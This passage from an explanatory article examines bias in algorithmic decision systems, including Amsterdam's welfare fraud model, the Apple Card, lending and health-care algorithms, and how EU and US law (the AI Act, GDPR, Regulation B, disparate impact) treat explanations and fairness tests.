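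The retrained model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants, and in Amsterdam's internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, now lists the model as out of use but still states that it treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive attributes.

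Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had two side effects. The gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, which is the kind of conflict that Chouldechova's formula predicts when base rates differ. The model had also already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. The city had not checked for it because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that correcting for migration background could leave a bias against narrower groups, such as migrant women.

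### The live pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It led to more investigations than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

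Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have struggled to justify a pilot of an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the team could not definitely say that the model was not discriminating, but he wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

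The cause of the observed reversal is a matter of inference. The large number of flags is fairly simple to explain, because a cutoff suited to training data in which over half the cases needed investigation was too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports found the change in bias harder to explain. The weights may have corrected a pattern in the old investigations that was weaker or absent among new applicants. Staff also decided which flags were wrong, so the reversal could partly reflect their judgements.

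The difference could also be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If it wrongly flagged 22% more women than men, that would be about 98 women, only 1.4 standard errors above the figure for men. The same percentage difference would be stronger evidence if there were more false alarms, so a report on a pilot of this size should give the counts and a confidence interval.

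It is also impossible to know whether the model was more biased than caseworkers would have been with the same applicants. The Pulitzer Center article says that a human would review each application that the model scored, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old screening, which ruled out a comparison. These accounts may both be right. According to the register entry, enforcement staff checked the applications that the model had flagged, while income support staff handled the rest and could still refer them for investigation. Staff therefore checked the model's flags but did not independently flag the same applicants, which a comparison would require.

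Ending the pilot did not remove the bias that the city had found in its own staff. In an October 2023 letter to the city's audit office, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, the city executive had argued that well-designed algorithms can be more objective than caseworkers, and that human bias is at least as hard to detect as bias in algorithms. A 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, lists the safeguards against bias in staff decisions: a second employee checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city does not ask applicants about religion or origin. None of these safeguards measures whether caseworkers wrongly flag one group more than another.

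### The role of the readable model

The interpretable model made outside scrutiny easier. The journalists could see all 15 inputs, and they built a hypothetical applicant to learn how the model would score a real one. But the city and the journalists found the biases they reported by comparing errors between groups. They could have done the same with an uninterpretable model, as long as they had the decisions, the results of the checks and each applicant's group.

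Because the model was additive, the city could have used its curves to calculate whether assets, addresses or past benefits produced most of the difference in average scores between Western and non-Western applicants. Repeating the calculation during the pilot would have shown which terms had changed. The published methodology and the register entry describe no such breakdown. To explain who was wrongly flagged, and not only who got high scores, the calculation would have to be limited to people whose applications needed no investigation, as in Begley and colleagues' decomposition of error rates.

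Because European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, the journalists sent code to city officials, who ran it and returned totals for each group. This arrangement could work for other public bodies, but the auditors have to trust the totals. When the city re-ran parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results, though the differences did not change the overall findings.

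### Apple Card and the missing explanation

Outsiders can rarely examine a lender's model in this way. In 2019 David Hansson received a credit limit on the new Apple Card that was twenty times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. *Promoting Fairness and Exploring Algorithmic Discrimination in Financial Decision Making*, a University of Strathclyde white paper (Jain, Bowden and Cummins, 2024), reports that customer service staff blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender.

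That reply could be true without explaining the difference. The white paper repeats one speculation, that the policy considered personal income and employment but ignored household finances. This would put homemakers, most of whom are women in the US, at a disadvantage. Women as a whole could still have had the same approval rate as men, so a test of statistical parity by sex might have found no disparity. New York's financial regulator investigated the card and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. One couple's credit limits are not enough to establish how the policy treated women in general, but the case illustrates why a list of excluded inputs is a poor explanation.

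### Dropping inputs or searching for another model

A lender that finds a gap can remove the inputs that contribute most to it, or look for a different model. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests financial technology, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University to examine the tools for both tasks. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), which updates research from April 2022, covers products from seven companies as well as open-source tools. The open-source tools included SHAP and LIME, according to Jain, Bowden and Cummins.

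A shorter paper from the same study reports that tools which automatically search for a range of less discriminatory models can improve fairness metrics, and contrasts these tools with less automated approaches. It treats transparency in lending mainly as a means to other goals, such as preventing discrimination.

The invented lender shows why a search can do better than removing inputs. At the cutoff of 0.75, which requires both a stable job and a favoured postcode, Shapley values assigned 30 points of the approval gap to the postcode and 22 to the job. The table compares that rule with three alternatives, again with the two inputs independent within each sex:

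| Rule for approval | Men | Women | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and postcode | 64% | 12% | 52 |
| Job only | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| Postcode only | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| Job or postcode | 96% | 58% | 38 |

The attributions are a poor guide to what a new rule will do. They assign 30 points of the gap to the postcode and 22 to the job, but removing the postcode narrows the gap by only 12 points, and removing the job narrows it by only 2. The rule with the smallest gap keeps both inputs and combines them differently, so a lender would not find it by deleting inputs. That rule also approves about twice as many people as the original, so the lender would need repayment data before adopting it.

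An automated search trains many candidate models, measures the accuracy and the gap of each, and presents those for which no other candidate is better on both. A person then chooses among them.

Other results also suggest that direct methods can work in lending. Jain, Bowden and Cummins cite a 2020 study by Dudik and colleagues, who used the open-source toolkit Fairlearn to reduce a gender gap in loan outcomes from 8 percentage points to 1. The change had no statistically significant effect on the lender's costs.

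Past lending data, however, show repayment only for people who received a loan. If a lender refused many creditworthy women, its records do not show that they would have repaid, and estimates of a new model's error rates based on those records cannot account for them. To measure how often its refusals are wrong, a lender has to approve some applicants it would normally refuse, ideally chosen at random.

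### Mortgages in Mississippi

Jain, Bowden and Cummins also ran their own lending experiment, which illustrates how easily a change in explanations can be mistaken for a change in outcomes. They used public records of 2018 mortgage applications in Mississippi and trained models to predict whether the lender had rejected each one. The protected attribute was age, recorded as whether the applicant was over 62. All the rejected applications had met the requirements of the loan's guarantor, such as the government-sponsored company Fannie Mae, but had then failed to meet the lender's own.

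The researchers compared two ways of balancing the training data by duplicating some records and removing others. The first balanced only approvals and rejections. The second also balanced older and younger applicants. They left the test data unbalanced:

| Result on the test data | Decisions balanced | Decisions and age balanced |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.672 | 0.649 |
| Rejected loans that the model would approve | 44.7% | 51.6% |
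| Loans classified correctly | 68.1% | 68.3% |
| Shapley value of age | Lower | Higher |

The white paper concludes that the second model gives fairer outcomes, because it would approve more of the loans that lenders had rejected. But the paper does not report approval rates for older and younger applicants. If all the additional approvals went to younger people, the table would be the same and the age gap would be wider.

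The Shapley values cannot settle the matter either, because they are averages of absolute values. A higher value means that age affected the predictions more, whether it helped or hurt older applicants. Elsewhere the white paper suggests comparing the Shapley values of a protected attribute in two models and treating the model with the lower values as fairer. By that standard, the second model is less fair. The researchers instead attribute the increase to giving the model enough older applicants to learn from, which is plausible but does not show who gained.

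The experiment showed that balancing the data by age changed how much the model used age and slightly reduced its AUC. Approval rates by age group on the same test records would show whether balancing also changed the outcome gap. Without repayment data, these rates would not show whether the original rejections were justified.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known case in health care involves a fault that input attributions are poorly suited to detecting. US health systems use commercial algorithms to identify patients with complex needs who should get extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a widely used algorithm that is typical of the industry. Among patients to whom it gave the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with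 more signs of uncontrolled illness.

The disparity arose because the algorithm's label was the cost of a patient's care, and the health system spends less on Black patients because they have unequal access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. If the number of places is fixed, the biased score excluded about 62% of the Black patients who should have qualified. This is consistent with the Social Science Research Council's summary of the paper, which puts the reduction in the number of Black patients selected at more than half.

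A simplified example shows why an attribution would miss this. Suppose that a model predicts next year's cost from last year's spending, that the two are always equal, and that race is not an input. The hospital offers help to anyone with a predicted cost above $7,000:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of chronic conditions | 3 | 4 |
| Spending per condition | $2,000 | $1,500 |
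| Average predicted cost | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Conditions needed to qualify for help | 4 | 5 |

The model predicts cost perfectly. All of its attributions go to past spending, which does determine future spending. The average predictions for Black and white patients are equal, so the attribution disparity is zero and penalising it during training would change nothing. Yet a Black patient has to be sicker than a white patient to get help. The error comes from the difference between cost and need, and an explanation of predicted cost contains no information about need.

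An auditor can find the fault by comparing scores with a separate measure of health, $H$. The score $s$ means the same for both groups only if

$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid s, A=0] = \mathbb{E}[H \mid s, A=1]$$

In the example, white patients with a score of $6,000 have 3 conditions, while Black patients with the same score have 4. Checking the score against actual costs would have found no problem, so detecting the disparity depends on choosing a measure of health that does not share the label's flaw. A count of diagnoses could also understate illness among people who see doctors less often.

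Replacing the label works only if the inputs contain information about illness. If past spending is the sole input, a model trained to predict the number of conditions will still rank patients by spending, and the same people will qualify. If the number of conditions is also an input, the model will rely on that input instead when the label changes. Comparing attributions before and after the change would then show how far the first model had relied on access to care, but someone has to doubt the label before making that comparison.

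Obermeyer and colleagues observed the difference in illness at the same score. The rise to 46.5% is a calculation of who would receive help under a corrected score. Neither figure measures how much healthier the additional patients would have become. Measuring that would require comparing similar patients who did and did not get the help.

### Other systems in use

In several other deployed systems, people found warning signs of discrimination in the inputs alone. COA, the Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers, uses an algorithm called GeoMatch to help decide where to place refugees with residence permits. According to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, researchers who analysed the agency's confidential documents found a report warning that some variables clearly related to ethnicity and created a high risk of discrimination, but the pilot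 went ahead anyway. In Denmark, an algorithm predicts whether benefit recipients are really single, according to an account of Amnesty International's research published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network. One of its inputs is whether a recipient's living patterns are "unusual" or "atypical", which could count against people whose families live differently from the majority.

These findings show a risk of discrimination but do not establish that outcomes differ between groups, because the model may give such inputs little weight. Measuring the effect requires either data on the decisions for each group or access to the model itself.

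Rotterdam had used an algorithm since 2018 to score welfare recipients for fraud risk. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how journalists tried to get the training data, the model file and the code. They obtained the model and could then test it on anonymised data about residents (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025). They found bias against women, parents and people who were not native speakers of Dutch. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The bias had therefore gone unnoticed because the city had not made a simple comparison, rather than because it lacked a better explanation method.

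Statistics on outcomes also showed that DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, disproportionately checked students with a non-European migration background who claimed the higher grant for living away from their parents. Weerts (2026) discusses the case in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that draws on interviews with 14 data professionals. She concludes that measures and technical repairs are never enough on their own to detect or prevent discrimination, because the harm also depends on what happens to the people selected and whether they can get a wrong decision corrected.

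Weerts also describes how selective checks can distort later data. If 10% of students in each of two groups break the rules, and an agency checks 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, its records will show violations by 2% of the first group and 1% of the second. A model trained on those records, with unchecked students counted as honest, will rate the first group as twice as risky, and an accurate explanation of the model will present group-related inputs as good predictors. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview with her university's magazine, Cursor, Weerts said that discrimination can only really be determined once it has occurred. An agency can at least shorten the delay by checking a random sample of people alongside those its model selects. The sample would reveal the true rate of violations in each group and supply the comparison that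 Amsterdam's pilot lacked.

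## What the law asks of these calculations

A random sample can show that an agency wrongly checks one group more often than another, but a court would still have to decide whether the difference is unlawful. Courts ask why a person or group fared worse and whether the organisation had a good enough reason. Discrimination law does not set a maximum attribution disparity or require equalized odds.

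### Four legal questions

In a direct discrimination case, the court decides whether the system treated someone worse because of a protected attribute. In an indirect discrimination case, it decides whether a neutral rule disadvantages a group, whether the organisation can justify the rule, and whether a less harmful rule would have served the same purpose. These questions call for different calculations:

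| Legal question | Relevant calculation | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system use the protected attribute? | Change only that attribute, or calculate its interventional Shapley value | Access to the model |
| Did a neutral rule disadvantage a group? | Compare approval or error rates between groups | Decisions and each person's group |
| Was the rule justified? | Measure how well its inputs predict a legitimate outcome | Later outcomes, such as repayment |
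| Would another rule do less harm? | Compare the gap and accuracy of alternative rules | All of the above |

Attributions are most useful for showing whether a system directly used a protected characteristic, such as sex or race. If the invented lender added 0.25 to every woman's score, the attribution of sex would be good evidence that the system treated men and women differently. An attribution of zero is weaker evidence that the lender did not discriminate, since it may have chosen to use postcode because postcode tracks race. Evidence of that choice would be in emails and meeting notes, not in the model.

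For group disadvantage, the court needs an outcome test, because a rule that ignores sex can still put women at a disadvantage.

Attributions can still help identify the rule that caused a disadvantage, which matters more in some legal systems than in others. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) compares employment cases in the US and the European Union. Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, a claimant has to show exactly which of the employer's rules caused the disadvantage. EU law has no equivalent requirement, so claimants there can establish an initial case more easily.

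A US claimant could use a Shapley decomposition to argue that one input caused most of a gap, but recalculating the decisions without that input would give more direct evidence.

### The 80% rule

US agencies adopted a simple measure of disadvantage in guidelines on hiring in 1978. It divides the protected group's selection rate by the other group's rate:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid \text{protected group})}{\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid \text{other group})}$$

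The guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. If a company hires 50% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.4. At a cutoff of 0.5, the lender's ratio is 40/80, or 0.5, which is also well below the threshold. An employer with a low ratio can still argue that its rule is a business necessity.

Kirat and colleagues note that the rule's relevance is disputed on legal and statistical grounds. The result depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, which passes, but the lender refuses women five times as often as men. The ratio also does not account for sample size. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 65% of the time.

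### Justification and less discriminatory alternatives

Suppose two lenders use the same rule for applicants with the same characteristics. At the first, 90% of borrowers with a stable job repay, compared with 60% of those without one. At the second, 80% of both groups repay. The attribution for job stability is the same at both lenders, but only the first has evidence that requiring a stable job serves a legitimate purpose.

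Even a justified rule may be unlawful if another would work as well and cause less disadvantage. EU directives require the means to be appropriate and necessary, and a rule is hard to defend as necessary when such an alternative exists. Kirat and colleagues explain that in the US, the claimant must show that the employer refused to adopt rules that could have reduced the disparity.

This is a heavy burden for a claimant outside the organisation, who would need the applicants' data to propose an alternative to the lender's strictest rule. That rule requires both a job and a favoured postcode. Accepting applicants with either one raises the impact ratio from 0.19 to 0.60, but the claimant would also need repayment data to show that the looser rule serves the lender's purpose. The lender can search for alternatives much more easily because it has the data and can compare equally accurate models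 before choosing one.

### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act makes the organisations that develop AI systems ("providers") and those that use them ("deployers") responsible for some of this work. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of these duties. The dates for the main provisions on bias and explanation are:

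| Provision | Who must do what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Providers examine their data for bias and mitigate it | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 13 | Providers give deployers information about the system | Same dates as Article 10 |
| Article 86 | Deployers explain individual decisions | 2 August 2026 |

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against them. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Doing this honestly might show a provider that it was using the cost of care as a measure of illness. The data must also suit the place where people will use the system. This requirement is sensible because fairness in Boston's X-ray models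 carried over poorly to other hospitals.

Article 10 does not name a fairness measure or set a maximum gap. A provider could examine its data by splitting gaps into explained and unexplained parts, or by searching for proxies. Neither method would show how the finished model treats each group, so the provider would also have to test the model's decisions.

Article 13 comes closer to an outcome test. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for a system must include its performance for specific groups "when appropriate" and its technical capacity to explain its output "where applicable". This information goes to the deployer, not to the people the system assesses.

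Article 86 gives those people a separate right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

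It is uncertain whether people can use the Article 86 right to an explanation in December 2026. The 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that it has no duty to explain before then.

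The Act generally covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A private lender could therefore keep using an unchanged scoring system from 2027 without ever meeting Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

### Testing for bias without holding sensitive data

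A lender has to know each applicant's ethnicity to compare approval rates by ethnicity, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts the use of "special categories" of data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. Sex and age are not special categories, so testing for gaps in approval rates by sex or age is legally easier.

The AI Act originally made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data when they needed it to detect and correct bias. Since the summer of 2026, a new Article 4a has extended the exception to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. They can use sensitive data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also secure the data, document why they needed it, keep it from other parties and delete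 it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

These limits protect people from misuse of their data, which could itself lead to discrimination, but they also make some audits harder. An outside auditor cannot receive the records but could send code for the organisation to run, as the journalists did in Amsterdam. The deletion rule suits corrections that last, but in Amsterdam the bias reversed after the city had corrected it. A provider that deleted its data after the first correction might have to collect it again to discover such a reversal.

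Another weakness is that the duty in Article 10 to look for bias starts in December 2027 at the earliest, although Article 4a already permits organisations to test for it with sensitive data. For deployers and for systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a explicitly creates no duty to test. An organisation that does not want to find bias can choose not to collect the data that would reveal it.

An employer can test a model by swapping the names on CVs, without needing to know any applicant's ethnicity, but this test does not measure how outcomes differ between ethnic groups among real applicants.

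### The logic of an automated decision

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment.

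According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on case C-203/22, a company that assesses credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

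That last suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. The court did not require any particular method, so an attribution could also meet the standard if the customer could understand it. The words "actually applied" could be a problem for methods such as LIME, which explain a model's decision using a simpler imitation of the model, because the two can disagree about a particular customer.

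A company cannot refuse simply by citing trade secrets. It has to give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which then balances the customer's right against the company's interest. National law cannot set a general rule that excludes the customer's right whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The ruling helps customers find errors and challenge decisions, but it concerns each customer's own data. The hypothetical lender could truthfully tell every refused applicant that a stable job would have got them the loan, without mentioning that it approves men twice as often as women.

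### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders had to explain credit refusals long before machine learning became common. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and marital status. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit (O'Shaughnessy, 2023, *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*).

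The reasons a lender gives must describe the factors it actually considered and include every principal factor. The lender does not have to explain how each factor affected the application. Regulation B sets no number of reasons, but its official commentary suggests that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. One acceptable way to choose the reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants.

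For an additive rule, that method gives the same numbers as the Shapley value with the population average as its baseline. If the invented lender refused a woman with neither a stable job nor a favoured postcode, her notice would list employment first. A man in the same position would also see employment listed first, however much refusal rates differed between women and men.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces Regulation B, stated that a model's complexity does not excuse lenders from giving reasons. It also warned that explanations based on approximate models might not be accurate enough. O'Shaughnessy reports that other analysts think many methods of explaining finished models can comply, but that the rules may lead lenders to prefer interpretable models.

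### The federal retreat from disparate impact

"Disparate impact" is the US term for the harm in indirect discrimination. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July. Bankers Compliance's *Disparate Impact Final Rule* quotes the rule's conclusion that disparate-impact claims "are not cognizable" under the Act, meaning that courts should not hear them.

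Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and instead looked for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A calculation showing that a model uses race, or documents showing that a lender chose an input as a stand-in for race, would be more relevant to that standard than a gap in outcomes, which would not meet it alone.

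Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not agree with the CFPB's reading of ECOA. A Mondaq article advises lenders to keep analysing disparate impact because liability continues under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A bank could therefore face a federal disparate-impact claim over a mortgage model, even though the CFPB would not pursue the same disparity in the bank's car loans. The lending rule does not affect employment claims under Title VII, because Congress wrote disparate impact into that statute in 1991.

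According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the rule also practically ends the ability of for-profit lenders to offer special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. A repair that uses the protected attribute to close a gap was already legally risky, and the rule gives lenders less room to try one.

State rules now matter more for lenders. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance vendor, lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states that still recognise disparate impact in lending. O'Shaughnessy describes a 2021 Colorado law that addresses unfair discrimination by insurers through rules for how they govern their algorithms. A 2019 Illinois law requires employers who use AI to assess video interviews to explain to applicants beforehand how the AI works and what general characteristics it considers. This explanation does not include selection rates for each group.

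### Do reasons help people to prove discrimination?

Supporters of explanation duties argue that people cannot challenge a decision they do not understand. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, uses this argument to support Article 86, including where decisions are discriminatory. In 1976 the US Senate expected that having to explain decisions would itself discourage lenders from discriminating. An officer at one lender told an interviewer that the duty makes developers ask, "are you comfortable telling the world that this is what you're relying on?"

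This effect is plausible for inputs that would embarrass a lender if named in a letter, such as attendance at a women's college. It is much weaker for employment or income, which lenders can name without embarrassment even when these inputs produce a large gap. O'Shaughnessy also cites concerns that explanations can make a system falsely appear unbiased and that they leave individuals to pursue remedies themselves. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect alongside the similar right in the GDPR.

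Collecting many explanations does not fully solve the problem. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the lender, which refuses 200 men and 600 women for lack of a stable job. A consumer group that collected all 800 refusal letters would find three times as many addressed to women as to men. But it would find the same letters if 1,000 men and 3,000 women had applied and the lender had refused 20% of each. The group also needs the number of applicants of each sex, which the letters do not contain.

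*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between local explanations, which cover one decision, and global ones, which cover the whole system. Article 86, the GDPR and Regulation B mainly provide rights to local explanations. A local explanation can reveal direct use of a protected attribute or help a claimant choose which rule to challenge. To prove indirect discrimination, the claimant usually also needs group figures from the organisation or a regulator.

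Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that enforce equality law can request documentation about a system through the authority that supervises the AI market, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer where necessary. This could give an equality body the system's performance figures for each group, which individuals cannot see. However, the body can request only documentation that organisations create or keep under the Act, and most of the duties to produce it for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027.
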